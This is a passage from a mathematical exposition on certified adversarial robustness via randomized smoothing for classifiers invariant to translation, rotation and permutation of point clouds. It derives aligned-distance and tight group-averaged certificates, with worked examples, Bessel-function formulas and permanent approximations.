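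The general condition is that noisy copies of a transformed input must have the same distribution as transformed noisy copies of the original. Schuchardt and colleagues state this condition for equivariant models as well. Independent uniform or Laplace noise meets it for permutations, translations and 90° rotations of a square image, which only permute the pixels.

Some recent smoothing methods adapt the noise to the input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives each coordinate its own noise level, which may depend on $X$. A permutation-invariant $g$ then gives a permutation-invariant $f$ only if the noise levels are permuted along with the points. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps the noise isotropic but chooses $\sigma$ separately for each input, and proves that the usual certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant within the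 certified region. To extend that certificate along orbits, $\sigma$ must also be constant on every orbit. The designer could ensure this by using an invariant network to choose $\sigma$.

### The aligned distance

The smoothing certificate covers a ball of radius $r = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ around $X$. A perturbed input belongs to the enlarged region exactly when some transformation brings it into this ball:

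$$\min_{t \in \mathbb{T}} \|t \circ X' - X\|_2 < r.$$

The left-hand side is the aligned distance, the distance that remains after the best transformation. Schuchardt and colleagues call it the action-induced distance and use it to define robustness for symmetric tasks. The guarantee holds on all of $\tilde{\mathbb{B}}$ even if nobody can compute this minimum. Computing it only serves to check whether a particular $X'$ is in the region.

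**Translation.** Write $\Delta = X' - X$ and let $\overline{\Delta}$ be the average of its rows, which is the average movement of the points. Shifting $X'$ by a vector $b$ changes the difference to $\Delta + \mathbf{1}_N b^T$. Its norm is smallest when $b$ cancels the average movement, so the aligned distance is $\|\Delta - \mathbf{1}_N\overline{\Delta}\|_2$. The two parts of the perturbation are perpendicular, which gives

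$$\|\Delta\|_2^2 = \|\Delta - \mathbf{1}_N\overline{\Delta}\|_2^2 + N\|\overline{\Delta}\|_2^2.$$

The ordinary certificate counts both terms against the attacker's budget, while the orbit-based certificate counts only the first.

As an example, take the four corners of the rectangle, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, so that $r$ is about 0.42. An attacker shifts all four corners to the right by 1 and moves the third corner a further 0.2 in the same direction:

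$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta - \mathbf{1}_4\overline{\Delta} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.05 & 0 \\ -0.05 & 0 \\ 0.15 & 0 \\ -0.05 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The raw norm is $\sqrt{4.44}$, or about 2.11, which is five times the certified radius. Subtracting the average movement of 1.05 to the right leaves an aligned distance of $\sqrt{0.03}$, or about 0.17. Only the orbit-based certificate covers this attack. The Gaussian formula gives $y^*$ a probability of at least 0.0004 at the perturbed input when applied to the raw norm, and at least 0.69 when applied to the aligned distance.

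Translation invariance helps a little even when the attacker moves only one corner. Moving one of $N$ points by a distance $m$ also moves the average, so the aligned distance is $m\sqrt{1 - 1/N}$. With four points, the certificate covers a single corner moving by up to about 0.49 instead of 0.42, but with 1,024 points the gain is negligible.

**Rotation.** The task is to find the rotation matrix $R$ that brings $X'R^T$ as close as possible to $X$. Expanding the square gives

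$$\|X'R^T - X\|_2^2 = \|X'\|_2^2 + \|X\|_2^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(RM), \qquad M = (X')^TX,$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms do not depend on $R$, so the best rotation is the one that makes $\mathrm{tr}(RM)$ largest. The matrix $M$ is only $2 \times 2$ or $3 \times 3$, however many points the cloud has. A singular value decomposition factors it as $M = USV^T$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_D$, the singular values. With $Q = V^TRU$,

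$$\mathrm{tr}(RM) = \mathrm{tr}(QS) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} Q_{ii}\,s_i.$$

$Q$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when $Q$ is the identity matrix, which means $R = VU^T$. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) gives this argument and credits the solution of this problem, called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, to Schönemann's doctoral thesis.

The matrix $VU^T$ may be a reflection, with determinant −1. If $f$ is also invariant under reflections, the certifier can still use it. If $f$ is invariant only under rotations, the certifier must flip the sign associated with the smallest singular value and use $R = V\,\mathrm{diag}(1, \dots, 1, -1)\,U^T$ instead. This version is the Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm. Kabsch and Umeyama justified it with Lagrange multipliers. *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall,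 2019) uses elementary linear algebra instead.

A quarter-turn about the origin moves the rectangle a raw distance of $\sqrt{20}$. The original and rotated clouds each have a squared norm of 10, and the singular values of $M$ add up to 10, so the squared aligned distance is $10 + 10 - 2 \times 10 = 0$. For the rectangle's mirror image in the vertical axis, the singular values also add up to 10, but the best alignment is a reflection, so the aligned distance is about 2.4 when only rotations about the origin are allowed.

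On real data, a small rotation is enough to move an input outside the ordinary certified region. The two-dimensional point clouds that Schuchardt and Günnemann made from handwritten digits have an average norm of 10.67, so rotating a cloud of that norm by 2° moves it by about 0.37. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.32.

**Rotation and translation together.** For any fixed rotation, the best translation aligns the means of the two clouds. The certifier can therefore subtract each cloud's mean and then solve the rotation problem. Lawrence and colleagues also prove this reduction. In the four-corner example, adding rotation invariance permits a further turn of about 1.1°, which lowers the aligned distance only from 0.173 to 0.168.

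**Permutation.** Each ordering of the rows of $X'$ pairs its points one-to-one with the points of $X$. The aligned distance is the square root of the smallest possible sum of squared distances between paired points. Finding it is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm, published by Harold Kuhn in 1955, solves exactly in polynomial time. For 1,024 points, modern versions need on the order of a billion steps.

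Permutation invariance covers more than exact reorderings. Suppose a cloud consists of two points on a line, at 0 and 1, and an attacker moves the first to 0.9 and the second to 0.2. The raw distance between the two clouds is about 1.2, but pairing each moved point with the nearest original point gives an aligned distance of about 0.22.

### All three at once: point cloud registration

Many point-cloud classifiers are invariant under permutation, rotation and translation together. The aligned distance is then

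$$\min_{P,\,R,\,c} \|P(X'R^T + \mathbf{1}_N c^T) - X\|_2,$$

and finding it is a form of point cloud registration, the problem of fitting one scan onto another without knowing which points correspond. If the certifier knew the right pairing, the singular value decomposition would give the rotation. If the certifier knew the rotation and translation, the Hungarian algorithm would give the pairing. Schuchardt and Günnemann note that the joint problem has no efficiently computable solution. Graphs present a similar difficulty. When the group reorders the nodes, the aligned distance is the number of edges to insert or delete, and Schuchardt and colleagues point out that deciding whether this is below a given limit is NP-hard.

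A natural approximation alternates between finding the best pairing for the current pose and the best pose for that pairing until nothing changes. No step can increase the distance, but the procedure can stop above the minimum. For example, suppose the rectangle is centred at the origin with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 0.5)$, and $X'$ is the same rectangle after a quarter-turn, with corners at $(\pm 0.5, \pm 1)$. The pairing step matches each corner with the nearest one. The best rotation for this pairing is no rotation at all, so the procedure stops at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, although the true aligned distance is zero.

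An error like this can't produce a false guarantee, but it can make the procedure miss safe inputs. Any transformation the procedure finds gives a distance $\hat{m}$ that is at least as large as the true minimum, so if $\hat{m} < r$, the minimum is also below $r$ and the prediction is safe. If $\hat{m} \ge r$, the test is inconclusive. With $r = 0.42$, the procedure fails to certify the turned rectangle, although it lies in the certified region. Running the procedure from several starting angles and keeping the smallest $\hat{m}$ can recover some of these missed inputs without risking a false guarantee.

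### When the invariance is only approximate

The two theorems assume exact invariance. But the Gaussian bound, as Zargarbashi and colleagues restate it, does not require $g$ to be symmetric, so we can derive a version that tolerates a small error.

Write $P(Z)$ for the probability that $g$ returns $y^*$ on noisy copies of $Z$, so that $P(X) = p$. Suppose the certifier has proved that no transformation in the group changes this probability by more than $\varepsilon$ (here a number, not a noise matrix), whatever the input:

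$$|P(t \circ Z) - P(Z)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } Z \text{ and all } t \in \mathbb{T}.$$

Let $X'$ be a perturbed input and let $t$ be a transformation that brings it to within a distance $d$ of $X$. The Gaussian bound applies to the aligned input $t \circ X'$, and undoing the alignment costs at most $\varepsilon$:

$$P(X') \ge P(t \circ X') - \varepsilon \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right) - \varepsilon.$$

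The prediction is safe if the right-hand side exceeds one half. Moving $\varepsilon$ to the other side and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the condition

$$d < r_\varepsilon, \qquad r_\varepsilon = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right)\right).$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the second term vanishes and $r_\varepsilon$ equals the usual radius. For small $\varepsilon$ the radius shrinks by about $2.5\sigma\varepsilon$, and it reaches zero at $\varepsilon = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$:

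| Proven bound $\varepsilon$ | Reduced radius $r_\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0 |

The attack on the four corners, which has an aligned distance of 0.17, remains covered as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.19. The reduction applies only to inputs that need aligning. The original ball of radius $r$ stays certified no matter how asymmetric the model is, because its proof doesn't use a transformation.

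The certifier could also transform $X$ first and then apply the Gaussian bound. This gives the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p - \varepsilon)$, which is never larger than $r_\varepsilon$ and is 0.26 instead of 0.29 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The advantage is that $\varepsilon$ has to hold only on the orbit of the clean input, while the first derivation also needs it to hold at the perturbed inputs.

For transformations that preserve distances, $\varepsilon$ is at most the probability that transforming a noisy copy changes $g$'s answer. For one transformation and one input, the certifier can estimate this probability by sampling. But the bound must hold for every transformation, and testing a few hundred random rotations proves nothing about the rest.

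**Interpolation.** Schuchardt and colleagues warn that image interpolation may break the equivariance of a model that is equivariant in principle. When software rotates a photograph by 30°, most of the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so it fills them in by averaging neighbouring pixels. Two turns of 15° then give a blurrier picture than one turn of 30°, and turning the picture back does not restore the original. These rotations therefore do not form a group, and the step that undoes the alignment is no longer exact. Interpolation also changes the noise. A new pixel halfway between four old ones averages four independent noise values, which halves the standard deviation, while a pixel that lands exactly on an old one keeps the full noise. Rotated noise therefore no longer has the same distribution as the original noise, and $\varepsilon$ has to account for both effects.

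**Numerical tolerance.** Point clouds need no interpolation, because their coordinates can take any value, but computers still round them. For example, a sum over the points can differ in its last digits when they are listed in another order. An error of that size changes the label only at a near-tie, either between two class scores or, in a model that uses principal component analysis, between two of the spreads that determine the canonical pose. If rounding reverses the order of two spreads, the model may receive the cloud in a quite different pose. So $\varepsilon$ depends on how often a noisy copy produces a near-tie, and not directly on the size of the rounding error. Schuchardt and Günnemann's switch from 8 poses to 48 handles most ties between spreads, though rounding could still determine whether a cloud exactly at the switching threshold gets 8 poses or 48.

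Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, applies the same idea to networks that predict how a scene will change as a robot acts. The certificate is a number of steps for which the prediction error should stay within a tolerance, and it holds with a chosen statistical confidence. With exact equivariance, calibrating it on one sector of directions is enough for all directions. Measured asymmetry is often small. The encoder of the three-dimensional model, for example, was equivariant only to within about one part in 10,000, so Wang adds a correction to the error bound. That figure comes from tests with random transformations, so it is an estimate and not the proven bound that $r_\varepsilon$ requires. One ordinary network without built-in symmetry violated its certificate in 40% of checks after calibration on one sector, and in 11% after calibration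 on four.

**Incomplete averaging.** Averaging a model over only some of the transformations in a group takes less computation than averaging over all of them. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier Than Exact Symmetry*, proved that the number of terms must grow in proportion to the size of the group for exact symmetry, but only with its logarithm for approximate symmetry. In their example of 100 rotations of the plane, an average over 5 random ones is already close to symmetric. But their error cannot serve as $\varepsilon$, because they measure the remaining asymmetry as a mean square over all inputs, and an attacker can pick an input where it is far above the mean.

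For rotations of a point cloud, the certifier can avoid this problem by applying a fresh, uniformly random rotation to every noisy copy before passing the copy to $g$. If the input has already been rotated, the combined rotation is still uniformly random, so the class probabilities are exactly the same and $\varepsilon$ is zero apart from rounding. The radius formula still holds because the Neyman–Pearson argument also covers randomized classifiers. The network doesn't need built-in symmetry, but it has to recognise objects at every angle; otherwise $p$ falls and the radius shrinks.

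## The best guarantee for a classifier known to be invariant

The orbit-based certificate uses the symmetry only to extend a ball along orbits. The ball's radius comes from the half-space classifier, which may not be invariant. If it is not, the certificate accounts for a classifier that $g$ cannot be, because $g$ is invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore looked for the best guarantee that follows from $p$ and the invariance together.

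This means adding the invariance to the worst-case problem as a second constraint:

$$\min_{h} \; \Pr[h(X' + \varepsilon) = y^*] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \Pr[h(X + \varepsilon) = y^*] \ge p, \\ h(t \circ Z) = h(Z) \ \text{ for all } Z \text{ and all } t \in \mathbb{T}. \end{cases}$$

If the minimum exceeds one half, then $f(X') = y^*$.

### One representative per orbit

The new constraint is awkward because it links the values of $h$ at infinitely many inputs. Schuchardt and Günnemann remove it with a canonical map $\gamma$, which sends every input to one chosen representative of its orbit. Two inputs in the same orbit have the same representative. Some possible choices are:

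- **Translation:** shift the cloud until its first point is at the origin, or until its mean is.
- **Rotation in the plane:** turn the cloud until its first point lies on the positive $x$-axis.
- **Rotation in space:** turn the first point onto the positive $x$-axis, then turn the cloud about that axis until the second point lies in the $xy$-plane with $y \ge 0$.
- **Permutation:** sort the rows in dictionary order.

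A few inputs have no unique pose, such as a cloud whose first point is already at the centre of rotation, but Gaussian noise produces such an input with probability zero. The map appears only in the proof, so the network doesn't need to contain it.

A classifier $h$ is invariant exactly when $h(Z) = h(\gamma(Z))$ for every $Z$, so we can replace $h(Z)$ with $h(\gamma(Z))$ throughout the problem. The problem then depends only on the values of $h$ at representatives, and the invariance constraint can be dropped because it does not restrict those values. The certifier can choose any label for each representative and copy it to the rest of the orbit.

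This leaves the original worst-case problem with $\gamma(X + \varepsilon)$ in place of $X + \varepsilon$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma solves it as before, provided the certifier knows how much more likely each orbit is for a noisy copy of $X'$ than for a noisy copy of $X$.

### Likelihoods averaged over the group

To find this ratio, split the coordinates of a cloud into its pose and its shape. Four points in the plane have eight coordinates. Under translation, two of these describe the pose and six the shape. Under rotation the split is one and seven, and under both together it is three and five. The density of a shape is the total density of all its poses:

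$$\bar\mu_X(Z) = \int_{\mathbb{T}} \mu_X(t \circ Z)\, d\eta(t).$$

Here $\mu_X$ is the Gaussian density of noisy copies of $X$, and $\eta$ is the Haar measure, which weights all transformations in the group evenly. For rotations of the plane, the angle is uniform, and for a finite group, the integral is a sum. The change of coordinates introduces a factor that depends on the shape, but this factor is the same for $X$ and $X'$, so it cancels in the ratio.

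The worst-case invariant classifier $h^*$ therefore returns $y^*$ when

$$\frac{\bar\mu_{X'}(Z)}{\bar\mu_X(Z)} \le \kappa,$$

with the threshold $\kappa$ set so that $h^*$ returns $y^*$ on exactly a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $X$. Its probability of returning $y^*$ at $X'$ is the tight bound. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove this for translations in any dimension, and for rotations, with or without translations, in two and three dimensions. Designers often average over a group to make a model invariant, and here the same averaging follows from the invariance constraint alone.

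One can also view the result as a statistical test between $X$ and $X'$ in which the observer sees only the shape of the noisy cloud, not its pose. This makes the two harder to tell apart, so it is harder to construct a classifier that treats them differently.

### Translation: no improvement is possible

For translation, let $\gamma$ subtract the mean, and write $\tilde Z = Z - \mathbf{1}_N \overline{Z}$ for the centred cloud. A noisy copy of $X$ becomes $\tilde X + \tilde\varepsilon$. Centring projects the noise onto the matrices whose columns each sum to zero, a space of $(N-1)D$ dimensions. Isotropic Gaussian noise remains isotropic under such a projection, with the same $\sigma$. The certifier is therefore comparing two Gaussians of equal spread, one centred at $\tilde X$ and the other at $\tilde X'$, and the half-space argument applies unchanged. The distance between the centres is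 $\|\Delta - \mathbf{1}_N\overline{\Delta}\|_2$, so the minimum is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta - \mathbf{1}_N\overline{\Delta}\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Schuchardt and Günnemann instead move the first point to the origin. This correlates the noise in the other points, because the noisy first point is subtracted from each, but correcting for the correlation gives the same formula.

It is also the formula behind the orbit-based certificate, which is therefore already tight for translation. The half-space itself shows why. The black-box worst case for the aligned perturbation $\tilde\Delta = \Delta - \mathbf{1}_N\overline{\Delta}$ depends on $Z$ only through $\langle \tilde\Delta, Z\rangle$. Shifting the cloud by $b$ adds

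$$\langle \tilde\Delta, \mathbf{1}_N b^T \rangle = \sum_{d=1}^{D} b_d \sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde\Delta_{n,d} = 0,$$

because every column of $\tilde\Delta$ sums to zero. This half-space is translation-invariant, so the new constraint does not rule it out, and it reaches the orbit-based bound exactly.

The attack on the rectangle shifted all four corners and moved the third a further 0.2. The half-space for this attack uses the horizontal position of the third corner minus the average of the other three. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, it returns $y^*$ unless this difference exceeds its clean value by more than 0.49. Shifting the whole rectangle leaves the difference unchanged, but the extra 0.2 lowers the probability of $y^*$ from 0.80 to 0.69, the value that the orbit-based certificate guaranteed.

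### Rotation: a strictly better bound

A half-space classifier cannot be rotation-invariant. In the plane, a half-turn about the origin takes $Z$ to $-Z$. If $Z is far enough beyond the boundary, $-Z$ lies on the other side, so the classifier assigns different labels to two points in the same orbit. In three dimensions, no rotation reverses all the coordinates, but a half-turn about an axis reverses the two coordinates perpendicular to it. The same contradiction arises if the axis is chosen so that at least part of the perturbation is perpendicular to it.

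This makes the orbit-based bound too low, because the half-space is the only solution of the black-box problem. The Neyman–Pearson lemma has a converse, which shows that every optimal classifier agrees with the half-space except on a set of probability zero. No invariant classifier does, so every invariant classifier has a strictly higher probability of returning $y^*$. Rotating $X'$ doesn't change an invariant classifier's probabilities, so the argument also applies after the best alignment. If $d$ is the aligned distance, $0 < p < 1$ and $X'$ is not simply a rotated copy of $X$, then the tight bound satisfies

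$$\min_{h} \Pr[h(X' + \varepsilon) = y^*] > \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

At the edge of the orbit-based region, where $d = r$, the right-hand side equals one half. The tight region therefore extends past this edge everywhere, though the theorem does not show how far.

The simplest example is a single point in the plane. Its orbit is a circle about the origin, so an invariant classifier can use only the distance from the origin. Let $X$ be the origin, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$. The black-box worst case has a straight boundary at a distance of 0.42, so the black-box guarantee extends only that far. The boundary of an invariant classifier must consist of circles about the origin. In the worst case it is a single circle of radius 0.90, which contains 80% of the noisy copies. The point can then move by up to 0.73 before the probability of $y^*$ drops to one half.

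If $X$ is at distance 1 from the origin, most of this advantage disappears, and the certificate covers moves of up to 0.44 directly away from the origin and up to 0.50 towards it. Larger circles around the origin curve less over the range of the noise, so the worst invariant classifier looks more like a half-space.

### The formula in two dimensions

As in the alignment problem, $\|ZR^T - X\|_2^2$ depends on the rotation $R$ only through the inner product $\langle ZR^T, X\rangle$. In the Gaussian density, the factor involving $\|Z\|_2$ cancels in the likelihood ratio and the one involving $\|X\|_2$ can be absorbed into the threshold, which leaves

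$$\beta_X(Z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle Z R(\omega)^T, X\rangle}{\sigma^2}\right) d\omega.$$

This shortcut does not work for translations, because they change the norm of $Z$. The integral of the exponential over all translations is infinite, so the derivation above uses the full Gaussian density.

As the angle $\omega$ varies, the inner product follows a cosine wave. Let $X^{\perp}$ be the cloud $X$ after a clockwise quarter-turn. The amplitude of the wave is

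$$A_X(Z) = \sqrt{\langle Z, X\rangle^2 + \langle Z, X^{\perp}\rangle^2},$$

and the integral is a standard function of it:

$$\beta_X(Z) = \mathcal{I}_0\!\left(\frac{A_X(Z)}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{I}_0(z) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} e^{z\cos\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

$\mathcal{I}_0$ is the modified Bessel function of the first kind and order zero. It equals 1 at $z = 0$ and grows almost exponentially for large $z$. The worst-case classifier returns $y^*$ when

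$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_0\big(A_{X'}(Z)/\sigma^2\big)}{\mathcal{I}_0\big(A_X(Z)/\sigma^2\big)} \le \kappa.$$

The amplitude $A_X(Z)$ is the largest inner product between $X$ and any rotation of $Z$, so it measures how well the two clouds match after the best alignment. The classifier compares how well $Z$ matches $X'$ with how well it matches $X$.

For the rectangle, with $\|X\|_2^2 = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the argument of the Bessel function at $Z = X$ is 40, and rotations within about 18° of the best one contribute roughly 95% of the integral. For larger clouds or less noise, this range is narrower, and the average depends almost entirely on the best alignment. The orbit-based certificate uses only the best alignment, so the tight certificate should offer little improvement when the cloud is large relative to $\sigma$.

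The two amplitudes depend on four inner products, which Schuchardt and Günnemann collect in a vector:

$$q = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\big(\langle Z, X'\rangle,\ \langle Z, X'^{\perp}\rangle,\ \langle Z, X\rangle,\ \langle Z, X^{\perp}\rangle\big).$$

Since $Z$ is Gaussian, so is $q$. Its distribution depends on $\|X\|_2$, $\|\Delta\|_2$ and two numbers that describe the direction of the perturbation,

$$\epsilon_1 = \langle X, \Delta\rangle, \qquad \epsilon_2 = \langle X^{\perp}, \Delta\rangle,$$

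all measured relative to $\sigma$. With $\|X'\|_2^2 = \|X\|_2^2 + 2\epsilon_1 + \|\Delta\|_2^2$, the mean of $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\big(\|X\|_2^2 + \epsilon_1,\ -\epsilon_2,\ \|X\|_2^2,\ 0\big)$$

for noisy copies of $X$, and

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\big(\|X'\|_2^2,\ 0,\ \|X\|_2^2 + \epsilon_1,\ \epsilon_2\big)$$

for noisy copies of $X'$. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} \|X'\|_2^2 & 0 & \|X\|_2^2 + \epsilon_1 & \epsilon_2 \\ 0 & \|X'\|_2^2 & -\epsilon_2 & \|X\|_2^2 + \epsilon_1 \\ \|X\|_2^2 + \epsilon_1 & -\epsilon_2 & \|X\|_2^2 & 0 \\ \epsilon_2 & \|X\|_2^2 + \epsilon_1 & 0 & \|X\|_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

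$\epsilon_1$ measures how far the perturbation stretches the cloud away from the origin, and $\epsilon_2$ measures how far it turns the cloud clockwise. Enlarging the cloud by a factor $1 + c$ gives $\epsilon_1 = c\|X\|_2^2$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0$. Moving the rectangle's third corner from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.4, 1)$ both stretches and turns the cloud, with $\epsilon_1 = 0.8$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.4$. The formula does not depend on the number of points, so a cloud of 1,024 points also reduces to four Gaussian numbers.

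### Computing the bound by sampling

There is no closed formula for $\kappa$ or for the final probability, so Schuchardt and Günnemann estimate both by sampling, with a confidence bound at each step:

1. Run $g$ on noisy copies of $X$ and compute a lower bound for $p$, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. Draw values of $q$ for noisy copies of $X$, compute the Bessel ratio for each, and sort the ratios. Choose one that, with high confidence, lies below the true threshold for the lower bound on $p$.
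3. Draw values of $q$ for noisy copies of $X'$ and count how many ratios lie below the chosen threshold. Turn the count into a lower bound for the probability of $y^*$, and certify the prediction if this exceeds one half.

Every error allowance gives a lower probability at $X'$, because lowering $p$ lowers the threshold, which in turn lowers that probability. If the lower bound on $p$ is 0.787, for example, the natural estimate of the threshold from 10,000 ratios is the 7,870th smallest, but the certifier takes roughly the 7,730th to be safe.

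All three bounds must hold at once. Schuchardt and Günnemann allow them failure probabilities of $\alpha$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha/3$, which add up to $11\alpha/6$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the result is guaranteed to hold with a probability of about 99.8%, not the 99.9% they state. Allowing $\alpha/3$ for each bound would restore the stated level. Another option is to assign most of $\alpha$ to the bound on $p$ and draw more samples in the other two steps, which do not run the network.

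With 10,000 samples per bound, the last two steps took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor. But the certifier has to repeat them for every $X'$, because the certified region, the set of all $X'$ whose exact bound exceeds one half, has no simple formula. Sampling only tests whether a particular $X'$ belongs to the region, and each test has its own small risk of error.

### Three dimensions, and rotation with translation

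A rotation in space has three angles. Integrating over one of them gives a Bessel function again, but the remaining integral over the other two has no known closed form. Schuchardt and Günnemann evaluate it numerically, using Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature of degree 20 in each angle. The integral depends on $Z$ only through the $3 \times 3$ matrix $X^TZ$, so the sampling steps again need only a few Gaussian numbers, at most 18 for the two clouds together. Computing a certificate took 6.3 seconds on average, because each sample requires its own numerical integrals.

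A numerical error in these integrals can make the certificate too strong. The true $h^*$ has the lowest probability at $X'$ of all invariant classifiers with the given $p$. A classifier based on slightly wrong integrals generally has a higher probability at $X'$, which the certifier would report as the guarantee. The risk is greatest when the cloud is large relative to $\sigma$. The integrand then has a narrow peak around the best rotation, which a coarse grid can miss unless the certifier aligns the clouds first.

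We can derive a bound that remains safe despite such errors. Let $L(Z) = \bar\mu_{X'}(Z)/\bar\mu_X(Z)$ be the exact ratio. For every invariant $h$ that satisfies the constraint on $p$, and for any threshold $\kappa \ge 0$,

$$\Pr[h(X' + \varepsilon) = y^*] \ \ge\ \kappa p - \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \kappa - L(X + \varepsilon))\big].$$

This holds because the left-hand side is the expectation of $L(X + \varepsilon)$ restricted to the noisy copies of $X$ on which $h$ returns $y^*$. Replacing $L$ with $\kappa$ gives at least $\kappa p$ and overstates the left-hand side by at most the expectation on the right. At the correct $\kappa$, the two sides are equal for $h^*$, so the bound is tight. If the certifier knows only a proven lower limit for $L$, using it in place of $L$ weakens the bound but keeps it valid.

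For a classifier that is invariant under both rotation and translation, the certifier subtracts the mean from $X$ and from $X'$ and then applies the rotation certificate. This works because centred noise is still isotropic and a rotation of a centred cloud is still centred. For the rectangle, centring lowers $\|X\|_2^2$ from 10 to 5.

Schuchardt and Günnemann did not derive a tight certificate for reflections. In two dimensions, their method extends easily to rotations and reflections together. Half of these transformations rotate $X$ and half rotate its mirror image, so the group average is the mean of two Bessel functions, one for $X$ and one for its mirror image.

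### Permutation: the average is a permanent

Schuchardt and Günnemann also left permutations open, although they expected that their method could apply. Permutations form a finite group, so the integral becomes a sum over all $N!$ orderings $\pi$ of the points. Up to a constant,

$$\bar\mu_X(Z) \ \propto\ \sum_{\pi} \prod_{n=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|X_n - Z_{\pi(n)}\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \operatorname{per}(K_X), \qquad (K_X)_{nm} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|X_n - Z_m\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

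Here $\operatorname{per}(K_X)$ is the permanent of the $N \times N$ matrix $K_X$. The permanent is defined like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Each entry of $K_X$ measures how plausible it is that the noisy point $Z_m$ came from the clean point $X_n$, and the permanent multiplies the entries within each one-to-one pairing of noisy and clean points, then sums these products over all pairings. The worst-case classifier returns $y^*$ when $\operatorname{per}(K_{X'})/\operatorname{per}(K_X) \le \kappa$.

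The orbit-based certificate uses only the best pairing between $X$ and $X'$, which the Hungarian algorithm finds quickly. *Testing correlation of unlabeled random graphs* (2020) makes a similar simplification when testing whether two graphs with unlabelled nodes are correlated. The optimal test averages the likelihood over all $n!$ ways to match the nodes, but this average is hard to analyse, so the paper uses the maximum instead.

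A computer can find the determinant of a $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix in a fraction of a second, but the permanent is far harder to compute. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it exactly is #P-complete, even when every entry is 0 or 1, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The theorem concerns arbitrary matrices, so it does not rule out a faster method for matrices built from Gaussian distances between points in two or three dimensions.

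Approximating the permanent is feasible in principle. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Õ(n³)-time FPRAS for the Permanent*, give a randomized algorithm that estimates the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix with non-negative entries to within a relative error $\delta$, with probability at least 3/4. Taking the median of repeated runs raises this probability as close to 1 as desired. The running time grows roughly as $n^3$, compared with roughly $n^6$ for the best earlier bound.

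Such estimates are enough for a valid certificate under the bound for inexact ratios. If each permanent is within 1% of its true value, the certifier divides the estimated ratio by about 1.02 to get a lower bound on the true ratio, and the final probability falls by at most four percentage points. But for $n = 1{,}024$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor $n^3/\delta^2$ in the running-time bound is about $10^{13}$, and the sixth power of a logarithm multiplies this by about two million. Each of the thousands of noisy samples needs two permanents.

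A deterministic method would avoid the chance of failure, but the known ones are much less accurate. *A deterministic (1+ε)ⁿ approximation for the permanent of a nonnegative matrix* (2026) guarantees an error factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^n$ in polynomial time for any fixed $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}024$ points, this factor is about 27,000. To keep it close to 1, $\varepsilon$ would have to shrink as $n$ grows.

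Schuchardt and colleagues certified permutation-invariant classifiers in 2023, again measuring distance after the best pairing, which gives the orbit-based certificate. No tight certificate for permutations appears to have followed.

The potential gain is large when many points lie close together. Suppose all $N$ points of a cloud coincide and an attacker moves one of them by a distance $m$. Every pairing is equally good, so the aligned distance is $m$. With $m = \sigma$ and $p = 0.8$, the orbit-based bound is 0.44, too low for a certificate. But an invariant classifier cannot identify which noisy point was moved, so the likelihood ratio reduces to an average of $N$ terms, one for each point.

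*Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (2022) analyses the same average in order to find out whether an observer of shuffled, noisy records could detect a change to one of them. Its formula gives the ratio a variance of

$$\frac{e^{m^2/\sigma^2} - 1}{N}.$$

The probability of $y^*$ can drop by at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the standard deviation. For $N = 1{,}024$ and $m = \sigma$, the drop is less than 0.02, so the tight bound is at least 0.78.

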